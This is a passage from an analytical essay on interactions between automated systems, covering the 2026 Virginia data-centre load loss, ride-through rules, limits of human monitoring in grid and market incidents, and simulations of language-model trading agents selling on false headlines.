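| Third attempt, other end | 82 | 81 |
| Second loss of demand | – | 91 (1,099 MW) |

The main loss in 2026 came eight seconds after the third dip, which suggests that counters were involved again. But Dominion's timeline also lists three capacitor banks at one second after the fault, apparently because high voltage had disconnected them by then. If so, some data centres had already left after the first dip or two, and the time given for the main loss may be when Dominion's instruments registered it rather than when it happened. In the engineering blog *Three Points on One Interconnection*, kilovar1959 also describes frequency rising immediately after the fault. Wharton said only that the loss was "likely due to voltage ride-through performance", which fits both explanations.

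The cause of the second loss is also uncertain. PJM says that the first group's departure raised the voltage, which made the second group leave. If PJM is right, losing the first 2,970 megawatts caused the loss of another 1,099, a feedback gain of 0.37. If the gain had stayed the same and nothing had intervened, further rounds would have brought the total to about 4,700 megawatts. But the second group left only ten seconds after the last failed attempt to reconnect the line, so the last two dips might have triggered its departure instead. In its conclusions, Dominion says that demand left "during the reclosing events" and does not mention high voltage as a cause.

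Either way, the second group was probably reacting to something other automated systems had done since the first fault. Interaction is therefore the best reading of the 2026 evidence, but the case for it is weaker than for 2024 because no final analysis has yet established what each group responded to.

### How much demand left, and how far the effects spread

Early reports put the loss at just over 3,000 megawatts, close to the size of the first group alone. Elbalad's *انقطاع كهربائي مفاجئ يهز أكبر شبكة في أمريكا ويعطل مركز بيانات ضخم*, an Egyptian news report based on CNBC's, gives this figure as about 3% of PJM's demand. PJM later reported that total demand on its grid had fallen by 3,779 megawatts, from 99,984 to 96,205. Dominion measured a drop of 3,869 megawatts in its own area, 22% of the demand there. The two groups add up to 4,069 megawatts, slightly more than either measured drop,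 perhaps because some data centres had returned before the second group left.

Frequency rose to 60.092 hertz. Assuming it started near 60 in both years, it rose by about 0.03 hertz for every 1,000 megawatts that left. The effect was small because the eastern grid is large. The surplus flowed to neighbouring areas, and PJM's exports grew from about 2,100 to 5,300 megawatts in 30 seconds.

*Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, Reuters, 2026) reported that Ting Labs' network of 1.4 million sensors had recorded voltage disturbances along the eastern United States and as far as Chicago. The company's chief executive, Bob Marshall, said the grid took about ten minutes to settle. Customers in northern Virginia noticed flickering lights and noises from their air conditioners and refrigerators. A blog post by theenergynewsbeat, *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted,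 But Sends A Huge Warning*, describes electricity flickering "on and off" from Chicago to Boston and Miami, which is hard to reconcile with PJM's finding that the grid suffered no significant effects on reliability.

Several automatic responses helped to hold the voltage down. Overvoltage protection disconnected capacitor banks, and power stations absorbed reactive power, including 266 megavars at one station near the data centres. Spain's wind and solar plants could not respond this way in 2025 because they operated at a fixed power factor. Within four minutes of the fault, two reactors were also absorbing reactive power. PJM's operators meanwhile told power stations to reduce output and corrected the imbalance in nine minutes, within the 30 that NERC's rules allow.

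The data centres' owners moved their demand back to the grid within half an hour, far sooner than in 2024. Neither NERC nor PJM reported any other customers losing power in either event, so both were near misses. Both were also some way from a blackout, though that margin could shrink as data centres grow. The two main clusters in northern Virginia have used up to 4,248 and 2,186 megawatts, so a fault affecting all their data centres could remove considerably more than 3,800 megawatts of demand.

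### The data centres' reasons for leaving

Dominion stressed that it had not disconnected anyone and that the data centres' own control systems had moved them to backup power. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said the relays had cleared an ordinary fault and the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid". He thought the data centres' settings were too sensitive.

Owners told NERC that they had designed these controls to avoid equipment outages. From inside a data centre, three dips in a minute look like the start of a longer power failure. The batteries hold only a short supply, and every return to the grid exposes the equipment to another dip. Switching to generators unnecessarily uses some fuel, but switching too late could interrupt services for many users. Where the computers kept running throughout the 22 July event, the controls did what the owners had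 designed them to do.

Each owner's decision has almost no effect by itself. At the rate observed in these events, a 50-megawatt data centre leaving the grid changes the frequency by less than 0.002 hertz. Its owner would bear any risk of staying connected, while everyone on the grid would share the benefit. This is the main argument for making ride-through mandatory. PJM had the same problem with wind and solar plants, and in 2019 it and its members approved voluntary guidelines for them.

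Data centres can comply with a ride-through rule without exposing their computers to low voltage if they run them on batteries during the dip, as many already do, and return to grid power promptly afterwards. A draft by a NERC working group therefore covers how quickly data centres should resume drawing power after a fault, as well as which dips they should withstand. Owners with flywheel systems would probably find a quick return harder, since they normally reconnect by hand. But if 1,500 megawatts of demand came back at once, frequency and voltage would drop suddenly, so NERC wants grid companies to agree with large customers on how fast they may reconnect.

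### Rules for large loads

Texas already has a ride-through standard for large computing sites, NOGRR282. *Large Load Risk*, from Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in the state, reports that NERC's working group recommended the standard as a starting point for requirements elsewhere. In November, Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, wrote that the first sites built to the standard were about to start operating, and took this as proof that firm rules need not slow the industry. Cooper runs ON.energy, which supplies power equipment to data centres and stands to gain from such rules. The sites had also not yet opened, so they could not show how well the standard works during a fault.

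National rules are less advanced. NERC issued its highest level of alert in May 2026. Developments Today's *NERC escalates concern over a new kind of grid instability* reports that NERC required grid companies and operators to take seven actions by 3 August. The actions concerned how these companies and operators model, study and protect the grid around computing loads. NERC's standards did not apply to the data centres themselves.

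On 16 July, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, ordered NERC to submit the first mandatory standards for computing loads by the end of the year. FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". The standards passed their final industry ballot in October, according to Walton (2026), *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. In November, NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

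NERC planned this first phase to cover the terms on which data centres connect and the information engineers need to model them, including how they respond to voltage dips. It left minimum ride-through requirements for a later standard, expected in 2027. Until then, a grid company may know that a data centre will disconnect after three dips, but no national rule will require the centre to stay connected.

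The standards apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. In April, NERC had proposed a lower threshold of 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*. The higher threshold spares owners of smaller sites the cost of complying, but a site's size is a poor guide to risk when many sites share a setting. Thirty data centres of 40 megawatts each would be exempt, yet together they could take 1,200 megawatts of load off the grid, almost as much as left at the third dip in 2024.

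PJM has moved sooner on ride-through, drafting *Minimum Voltage Ride-Through Requirements for Large Computational Loads* (2026) in September, with the same thresholds of 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts. In October, FERC approved a PJM registry of large electricity users that will record each site's location and growth plans, as T&D World reports in *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. The registry could help planners see where demand is concentrated, but it does not require these users to stay connected.

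David Souder, who directs system operations at PJM, said that ride-through requirements need to be in place before a data centre connects. Such requirements are easier to apply to new sites than to those that left the grid in 2024 and 2026, which might need changes to equipment already in use, as Germany's solar panels did.

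## Why people monitoring these systems did not stop them

PJM's operators took nine minutes to correct the imbalance of July 2026, but the data centres had finished leaving the grid after 91 seconds. People also acted too late in most earlier cases, though they often had much more time. Times in the table run from the trigger to the most extreme price, the lowest frequency or the largest loss.

| Case | Trigger | Time to worst point | First effective human action | Automatic brake | Interaction |
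|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of October 1987 | Trade and takeover-tax news | Four trading days | Futures halt the next day | None | Disputed |
| North America, 2003 | Loss of a line in Ohio | About 65 minutes | None before the blackout | Load shedding, failed in some areas | Established |
| Europe, 2006 | Loss of an overloaded line | About 15 seconds | Grid rejoined after 38 minutes | Load shedding, worked | Established |
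| Flash crash, 2010 | Sale of 75,000 futures | 13 minutes (futures) | None before the pause | Five-second pause, then recovery | Established |
| Amazon book, 2011 | Two pricing rules | At least ten days | Price reset a day after the peak | None | Established |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code on one server | About 45 minutes | Router stopped after 45 minutes | Limit that could not block orders | Absent |
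| US Treasuries, 2014 | Unidentified | 6 minutes | None identified | None on bond platforms | Disputed |
| South Australia, 2016 | Tornado damage to three lines | About two minutes | Restoration within three hours | Load shedding, too slow | Established |
| Pound, 2016 | Unidentified | 38 seconds | None identified | Pause in futures only | Disputed |
| Volatility funds, 2018 | 4% fall in US shares | About 45 minutes | None before the funds had bought | None on the funds' purchases | Established |
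| Frozen measurement, 2019 | Failed telecommunication line | About 32 hours | Serbian plant kept running; error corrected after 44 hours | French industrial customers cut off, worked | Absent |
| Great Britain, 2019 | Lightning | 76 seconds | Customers reconnected within 45 minutes | Load shedding, worked | Established |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Typing error | About 5 minutes | Trader cancelled within 14 minutes | Order blocks, stopped most of the sale | Disputed |
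| Iberia, 2025 | Lower renewable output, rising voltage | 84 seconds | None before the blackout | Load shedding, probably raised voltage | Established |
| Cryptocurrencies, 2025 | Tariff announcement | About 30 minutes | None identified | Auto-deleveraging, mixed effects | Established |
| Virginia, 2024 | Short circuit | 16 seconds | Operators lowered the voltage | None identified | Established |
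| Virginia, 2026 | Short circuit | 91 seconds | Imbalance corrected in nine minutes | Voltage controls, helped | Disputed, but likely |

Seven of the 17 cases reached their worst point within about two minutes, and six of those seven were on power grids. Another seven took at least half an hour, so lack of time cannot be the whole explanation.

### Too little time

An operator has to notice a problem, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. Spanish operators could not complete these steps for a set of shunt reactors in 84 seconds. Operators in Ohio in 2003 had about an hour before the fast cascade began, so they ran short of time only in the last few minutes.

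The 2010 flash crash falls between these extremes. The UK government's *Quantifying instabilities risks in subsecond algorithmic trading* argues that a person with a way to halt enough of the trading could in principle have stopped it. But that person would also have needed the authority to close a market in which nobody had found an error.

### Missing information

FirstEnergy's operators lacked alarms, but E.ON Netz's dispatchers in 2006 and Australia's grid operator in 2016 each lacked information about a protection setting rather than a live measurement. Their screens did not show these settings, so paying closer attention to them would not have helped.

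The neighbouring grid company knew how it had set its own relay, and the manufacturers knew how they had programmed the turbines. Grid operators could have asked for these settings months in advance. Trading firms have more reason to keep their programs secret, so an exchange cannot easily collect the same information from them.

### A wrong diagnosis with time to spare

Knight's staff had 45 minutes to respond, but they removed code that was working. TenneT's staff had 44 hours, but they compared two copies of the same frozen reading, which could not reveal the fault. A desk at Citigroup received hundreds of alerts about the firm's own orders but looked elsewhere for the cause of the market's fall.

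More people watching would not have helped if they had relied on the same misleading evidence. TenneT needed a measurement from a separate source, and Knight needed a way to switch off its router before finding out why it was malfunctioning.

### Chiodo and Müller's argument

Chiodo and Müller illustrate their concern with a dinner party. A host thought it rude to leave a guest's plate empty, and the guest thought it rude to leave food, so the host kept serving and the guest kept eating. A bystander who understood both customs ended the loop by explaining each to the other. Their argument about automated systems has four premises:

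1. Automated systems increasingly share the same surroundings, and the people who run each one often know little about the others.
2. Rules that are sensible separately can form a feedback loop that grows exponentially.
3. The loop can grow faster than people can detect it and respond.
4. Even a slow loop can escape notice, because nobody sees all of it or because people get used to its effects.

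They conclude that human monitoring is necessary but cannot be relied on to contain such loops. To support the third premise, they imagine the two Amazon sellers changing their prices ten times a second instead of once a day. A $20 book would then cost more than $2 million within five seconds. The calculation is correct, and the grid cases show that real disturbances can also spread too quickly for people to stop them.

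Their market examples are less convincing on speed. They describe the losses at Knight as happening "in the blink of an eye", although 45 minutes was long enough for staff to attempt a repair. They also suggest that getting a company's approval to respond to the flash crash might have taken longer than the crash itself. That is plausible, but a firm can shorten the delay by authorizing staff in advance.

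The fourth premise has better support, because people often did not know how other companies' equipment would respond. But people can sometimes learn some of what they don't know. Eisen worked out both Amazon sellers' rules with a web browser, and the companies coordinating Europe's grid realised in 2019 that some of their data must be wrong, though they could not tell which company's.

People also contained some disturbances. Operators in 2006 prevented a second split of the European grid, and Citigroup's trader cancelled the remaining orders three and a half minutes after finding the mistake. In both cases automatic systems had already limited the damage. The evidence supports Chiodo and Müller's conclusion for the fastest stage of a failure, but supports it much less for the hours before that stage or the recovery afterwards.

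### Price spikes that last less than a second

Chiodo and Müller also cite a study of price changes that were too fast for anyone to stop by hand. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) reports 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in share prices from 2006 to 2011, or about 12 per trading day. In each, the price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds.

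An earlier version of the study, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), compares these events with human reaction times. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise she is in checkmate, and people often need about a second to notice a signal and act on it. Events lasting longer than a second followed a power law, a statistical pattern in which events become rarer at a steady rate as their size increases. The pattern no longer held when the analysis included spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds and crashes shorter than about 650.

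Johnson and colleagues interpret this as a change to an "all-machine phase", in which programs set prices without human influence. In their model, very fast programs use little information and so have few strategies to choose from. If 1,000 programs share 16 strategies, many have to use the same one and will trade together. This common response can become an interaction when the programs react to the new price. The model reproduces the pattern in the data, but the paper acknowledges that other explanations might too.

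*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) attributes such crashes to US order-routing rules, which protect the best price displayed on each exchange but not the next-best prices behind it. A trader using an intermarket sweep order sends orders to take the best prices on other exchanges and lets one exchange fill the rest from its own order book.

Suppose exchanges A and B each have a buyer for 100 shares at $20. At lower prices, A has buyers for 300 shares at $19.90 and 500 at $19.70, while B has buyers for 1,000 at $19.99. A trader selling 1,000 shares can sell 100 on B and the other 900 on A. The price on A then falls by 1.5% without any other program reacting, even though B still has buyers at $19.99.

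Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 events from September to November 2008 and May 2010, which lasted 413 milliseconds on average. They attributed 67.85% to sweep orders and 4.64% to exchanges' automatic routing, and could not classify the other 27.51%. The average gap between buying and selling prices on the affected exchange rose from 0.46% in the minute before an event to 1.32% in the minute after, so trading stayed expensive long after the price had stopped moving.

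Johnson and colleagues argued against a regulatory cause because crashes and spikes were about equally common, while a rule such as a restriction on short selling would affect only falls. That argument does not rule out sweep orders, because traders can use them to buy as well as sell. But a sweep order's label shows only how a trader sent it, so a program might still have sent it in response to other programs. Golub and colleagues themselves suspect high-frequency traders.

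Later evidence suggests that large orders caused many mini flash crashes. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) examined 5,529 events in S&P 500 shares during 2007 and 2008. In 57% of crashes and 60% of spikes, one order moved the best price by at least 0.5%. In 40% of crashes and 45% of spikes, one order met the full 0.8% threshold. However, the data recorded times only to the nearest second and did not identify who sent the orders.

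The role of interaction in these events is therefore disputed. The events are also a poor model for a market-wide crash, because high-frequency traders behave differently when several stocks move sharply at once. *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found that they absorbed other traders' orders when one stock moved sharply, but took more liquidity than they supplied when several did. The paper found little evidence that high-frequency traders caused the movements. Nobody monitoring the market can react in time to stop a 413-millisecond price spike, but regulators can change routing rules beforehand. Golub and colleagues suggested that regulators consider banning sweep orders.

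### Registers and licences

Chiodo and Müller propose a register of the riskiest automated systems, describing who controls each one, where it operates and how it behaves. It would help only if it contained the right details. Australia's grid operator already knew where the wind farms were, but needed to know what conditions would make them disconnect. A register of disconnection settings is practical for grids because many responses depend on a few numbers. Trading firms may change their programs often, and Chiodo and Müller recognise that these firms would object to revealing their strategies.

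Chiodo and Müller also propose licences for companies or individuals who develop or run automated systems. Applicants might have to pass a test, and could lose their licence if their work caused harm. They see no strong reason to limit licences to high-risk fields, because they expect licensing to cost little. But Knight and Citigroup made their mistakes despite detailed rules on trading controls. A licence might encourage companies to install software more carefully, but it would not reveal how one company's properly working equipment affects another's.

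Chiodo and Müller argue that even partial measures are worthwhile by counting pairs of systems. *N* systems form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so twenty systems form 190 pairs and ten form 45, or 24% as many. The proportion approaches a quarter as *N* grows, so the claim that halving the number of systems quarters the possible interactions is arithmetically sound.

Registers and licences do not remove systems, however. In their calculation, Chiodo and Müller assume that making one system safe also makes every pair containing it safe. If regulators make ten of the 20 systems safe, 45 pairs contain two safe systems, 100 contain one and 45 contain none. On this assumption 145 of the 190 pairs are safe, but the number falls to 45 if both systems in a pair must be made safe.

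Some pairs of systems are also much more dangerous than others. Two pricing rules together drove a book's price past $23 million, while most pairs of devices on a continental grid barely affect each other. Chiodo and Müller estimate that a 50-fold increase in uncontrolled systems would create 2,500 times as many interactions, but concede that these would not all add equally to the risk.

The number of pairs also does not account for the size of each system. If 20 volatility funds merged into ten funds twice as large, there would be 76% fewer pairs, but the funds would still need to buy just as many futures after a price rise. Germany reduced the danger from its solar panels by changing their settings, not by reducing their number.

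### What automatic brakes need

Chiodo and Müller's third proposal is to require automatic shutoffs that activate when a system operates at an unusual speed or scale. This directly addresses people's lack of time to intervene, but the threshold is hard to choose. They suggest that a limit of $1 million of trades a minute could have saved Knight. That limit would allow $390 million of trades over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, far too little for a broker of Knight's size. Knight's own position limit would have been better if it had been able to block orders.

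Chiodo and Müller add that only one of the systems in a collision needs an effective shutoff. This was true of the two booksellers, but automatic shutoffs also contributed to the 2003 blackout, the flash crash and the South Australian blackout. Each shutoff protected its owner's equipment or money but made conditions worse for everyone still connected or trading.

A safeguard that slows or stops a whole market or grid has to work from correct measurements. The California inverters disconnected because they measured the grid's frequency incorrectly, and Auto Hold stopped updating an index because the correct new values looked like errors. Waiting longer or checking an independent source can prevent such mistakes if the feedback loop leaves enough time.

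The brake also has to cover the places where the disturbance can continue. In 2010, the New York Stock Exchange could switch a share from automatic trading to a manual auction for up to a minute or two after its price moved, usually by 1% to 5%, but sellers could still use other exchanges. On a grid, settings must be coordinated so that load shedding acts before generators disconnect, and so that thousands of devices do not disconnect at the same threshold.

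Finally, the system needs a safe state to fall back on. The Chicago exchange's five-second pause provided one, which IFM (2011) calls a "reserve" state. The pause gave buyers time to return, and nobody's holdings of the futures changed while it lasted.

Chiodo and Müller compare automatic shutoffs to a household safety switch, but a grid cannot pause as a house can. Its safe state is a smaller group of generators and customers that keeps running with supply, demand and voltage in balance. Load shedding, which disconnects some customers, can preserve that balance when power is short, but not when voltage is already too high, as it was in Iberia. An automatic shutoff also needs a safe way to restart, because German wind turbines that reconnected too early in 2006 nearly split the grid a second time.

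According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the two US regulators thought the five-second market pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after major news. A longer pause would give people more time to find out what had happened, but it would stop traders from closing losing positions.

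## Whether the record applies to trading and control by AI agents

Most of the programs in these cases followed fixed rules, while an AI agent works out its own steps towards a goal, often using a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text). *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2010 flash crash as a warning of what might happen when many such agents react to one another.

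They argue that competition forces firms to use trading programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them, which leaves little chance to intervene once a feedback loop starts. They expect more instability of this kind as fast AI agents spread. Many agents will probably also run on a few underlying models, because training one is so expensive, so the agents may sell at the same moment for the same reason. The 2010 crash supports the part of this argument about feedback loops, but it cannot show how many AI agents will trade, how similar they will be or how fast they will act.

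### AI agents in use

Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare in 2025. In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, cited a review by market practitioners as evidence that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She warned that this could change quickly.

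Small investors may be adopting AI trading agents faster. The US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026 (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*). The number of accounts does not show how much the agents trade or how often a person approves their orders.

Two much larger figures do not show how many AI agents decide for themselves what to trade. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues write in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* that algorithmic trading based on machine learning makes up 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets, but a program can use machine learning only to predict a price or time an order. In a poll in Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, 88% of finance professionals reported no working rules for governing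 AI agents. The respondents were LinkedIn users who chose to take part.

Hammond and colleagues listed energy management among the likely future uses of AI agents. A language model that needs seconds or minutes to decide would be too slow to do the job of a protection relay. It could schedule batteries or car chargers, and the main danger would then be the familiar one of many devices responding to the same price.

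### The quantitative funds of August 2007

Firms can end up making the same trades without sharing a supplier. In the week of 6 August 2007, many hedge funds that chose shares with computer models suffered unusually large losses, even though each fund had developed its models separately and kept them secret.

Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo could not see the funds' trades, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts (borrows and sells) those that did better. The amount it trades of each share is proportional to the gap between that share's return and the average. If the average share rose by 1%, the strategy buys three times as much of a share that fell by 2% as of one that did not move.

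The strategy's average daily return had shrunk from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, which gave funds a reason to borrow more. Khandani and Lo therefore also calculated its returns with leverage of 8 to 1:

| Date in August 2007 | Basic strategy | With leverage of 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

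A leveraged fund following this strategy lost about 25% in three days. If it kept all its positions, it recovered most of this loss by the end of Friday and was only about 7% down, but if it sold on Thursday to limit its losses, it missed the recovery.

Khandani and Lo propose that at least one large fund had to close its positions quickly, perhaps because lenders demanded more collateral. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases raised the prices of shares they had sold short. Those funds then had to reduce their positions too. The rebound on Friday fits this explanation, since bad news about the companies would not have disappeared overnight.

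The episode is good evidence that similar strategies can spread losses between firms with no other connection. It is weaker evidence about automation, because models chose the shares but people may have decided when to cut the positions, and the funds' own trades are not public. The role of interaction between automated systems is therefore disputed.

### Whether language models act alike

A Federal Reserve study found less herding among language models than among people. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee gave models the role of the human traders in classic laboratory experiments. Each trader has a private clue about what an asset is worth and can see how earlier traders acted. People often ignore their own clue and follow the others. The models mostly relied on the clue, although explicit instructions to maximise profit could induce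 them to herd.

This is reassuring about copying, but agents can sell together without copying each other. If a thousand agents receive the same false report, they can all sell at once even if each ignores the others. This shared response can become an interaction once prices fall, because agents may then react to the effects of each other's sales.

Several studies that Wang and Saxena summarise suggest that language models make similar mistakes. In one, ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. Under the standard formula, *n* forecasters whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so 1.4 implies a correlation of about 0.7. In a market simulated by Ross and colleagues, models that had read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and more capable models acted more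 alike.

The type of AI also matters. Anand and colleagues, writing for the European Central Bank, simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. Withdrawals can harm the investors who remain, so an investor who expects others to leave has a reason to leave first. Some of the simulated investors used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error, and others were language models.

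The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund's investments were strong. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect": an investor who once loses money by staying avoids staying again, and so never learns that staying usually pays. The language models never withdrew from a strong fund, which makes a run on a healthy fund less likely. But they were unpredictable when the fund's condition was middling, which makes them harder to plan for.

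*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which herding is one of three ways AI adoption makes markets riskier. Such a model can show the consequences of herding, but experiments are needed to measure how much agents herd.

### False headlines in 2013 and 2025

Markets have already reacted to false news at a speed that suggests automated trading. On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. US shares fell by about 1% within a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly after the agency denied the report. Wang and Saxena put the temporary loss at $136 billion and blame automated systems that acted on a single unverified headline.

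Programs that scanned Twitter probably sold, but a person can also read a tweet and sell within a minute, and a market maker's program can withdraw its offers just because prices are falling. The size and speed of the fall do not show how much each contributed.

People were even more obviously involved on 7 April 2025, when shares were falling because of President Trump's tariffs. Posts on X falsely claimed that his adviser Kevin Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause. The television channel CNBC displayed the claim and Reuters repeated it. The S&P 500 swung from a loss to a gain of more than 3% within minutes, then dropped back when the White House denied the report. Trading programs may have reacted to the headline first, but people watching television could also have bought shares.

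False reports could crash a share price long before language models existed. In 2000 a fake press release about the technology company Emulex wiped out $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. It is disputed how much automated systems interacted in the 2013 and 2025 episodes. In the first stage of each, traders and programs may have mostly reacted to the same words rather than to each other.

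### A simulated market of language-model traders

Wang and Saxena tested how three language models react to such headlines. The models came from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, and are called Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini here. Each managed 300 shares and saw recent prices, sometimes with an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. The models differed much more when only the price changed. Luna did nothing, DeepSeek often sold after large falls if it was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought.

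The researchers also replayed real hoaxes. All three models always sold after the Emulex press release. DeepSeek and Gemini almost always sold after the Associated Press tweet, while Luna usually held its shares and replied that the report needed confirmation. When the researchers replaced "the President" in the tweet with Barack Obama's name, which the original had included, Gemini's rate of selling fell from 96% to 28%. In most of the cases where it did not sell, it recognised the hoax. Gemini was cautious because it remembered the event, which would not help with a new hoax.

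Wang and Saxena then used these answers to control hundreds of agents in a simulated market for a single stock worth $100 a share. Other traders bought 80 shares a second for each dollar that the price fell below $100. A program selling 200 shares a second should therefore hold the price about 2.5% below its value, and in the simulation the price fell 2.6%.

Each agent made a decision every four minutes, but not all at the same moment. If 400 agents sell 300 shares each within four minutes, they sell 500 shares a second, which should lower the price by about 6%. The price fell further in the simulation, by 9.6%, because each agent sold everything in one order and the market became thinner as prices moved more.

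The next table gives the share of runs in which the fake report led to a fall of at least 5%, with agents that traded as DeepSeek did unless stated otherwise:

| Version of the simulation | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93% | 100% |
| All three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five kinds of investor, such as savers and day traders | 4% | 100% |
| Report reaches only half the agents | 0% | 100% |
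| Twice as many buyers at low prices | 0% | 100% |
| Agents decide at different intervals, from 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

Mixing the models hardly helped, because all three sold in response to the report. Varying the intervals helped far more, as staggering does for solar panels or car chargers, but with 600 agents the market still crashed in 97% of runs. Real agents do not share a clock, so the last row is probably closer to an actual market than the first.

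The agents could also amplify a crash they had not started. Other traders' sales lowered the price by 9.2% without agents, 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and 10.8% with 400 Gemini agents. Luna agents made no difference. The amplification reflects interaction as well as a common response, and it depends heavily on which model people use.

These results show that the mechanism is possible, but not how likely it is. The simulated share was thinly traded, and the agents had no limits on their losses. When the market was five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to make it crash in every run. That is only about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts, but those accounts would all have to hold the same share and follow the same model.

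The simulation is more useful for comparing safeguards. The price bands that US exchanges use did not pause trading in any of 300 runs with the fake report. The agents sold over four minutes, so the five-minute average that sets the band fell along with the price. A rule that froze the agents' new orders after a sharp fall, without consulting a language model, reduced the drop from about 9.6% to 1.1%.

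Loss limits worked only when they stopped an agent from trading. When a limit made the agent sell its shares instead, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each sale pushed other agents past their limits. Forced liquidation in cryptocurrency markets works the same way.

### Speed and flexibility

AI agents can be much slower than older trading programs. Wang and Saxena found that TradingAgents, the most widely used of the 15 academic designs they examined, took more than four minutes to reach a decision in its fastest configuration. High-frequency programs need less than a ten-thousandth of a second. A firm could, however, let a language model choose a strategy and leave the trading to a fast conventional program.

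Slow agents can still cause a crash if enough of them sell within the same few minutes. In a simulation with 400 DeepSeek agents, a crash that the agents did not start deepened from 17.3% to 35.9% when they made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes.

Flexibility can help, as when Luna asked for confirmation, which a program looking for the word "explosion" would not do. But programs that learn can also discover harmful strategies that nobody intended. Aldridge and Krawciw describe simulations by Dou and colleagues in which learning programs kept profits artificially high without communicating. In other simulations, such programs either failed to coordinate, which steadied prices, or learned to profit together from bubbles, which made prices less stable.

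In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI agents are different in kind from earlier trading programs because they can learn how people think, while people may be unable to understand or predict the agents. He recommends keeping some markets separate so that people have something to fall back on.

If he is right, the difficulty is greater than the earlier cases suggest. No single number describes how a language model will react to a headline, as one does for a bookseller's pricing factor or a relay's setting. Wang and Saxena's tests show that researchers can still measure a model's behaviour without understanding its inner workings, but changing one name in a tweet altered the result.

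### Findings and forecasts from central banks and the IMF

Tobias Adrian, who leads the International Monetary Fund's work on financial surveillance, published an essay on AI in July 2026, reposted as *The IMF says stronger oversight, better data, and deeper coordination are needed*. He finds that AI has so far changed trading gradually, and that some AI-based funds adjust their holdings much faster than traditional ones. He forecasts that faulty code may matter less in future crashes than large numbers of AI systems responding to the same news at once.

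The forecast has a partial precedent in 2010, when many programs were already reacting to the same falling market. Adrian also expects that well-governed AI could make decisions more varied, which would have the opposite effect.

Official warnings about AI in markets often concern share prices rather than trading by AI agents. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), published on the IMF's blog in October, warned that disappointing profits could cause the prices of AI-related assets to fall. This could happen even if people made every trade.

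The Bank of England has treated herding by AI agents as a question to test. In April it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach (Insurance Journal, 2026). In a June speech, Breeden said that agents could make markets more volatile if they responded similarly to the same triggers. Wang and Saxena write that the Bank warned of a "market meltdown" that summer. Breeden used those words in her speech when discussing whether markets might need an emergency stop if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but she did not say how likely that was.

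The Bank of England is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of its advisory group on AI cautioned against trying to forecast specific outcomes and instead recommended wargames to explore how things might fail.
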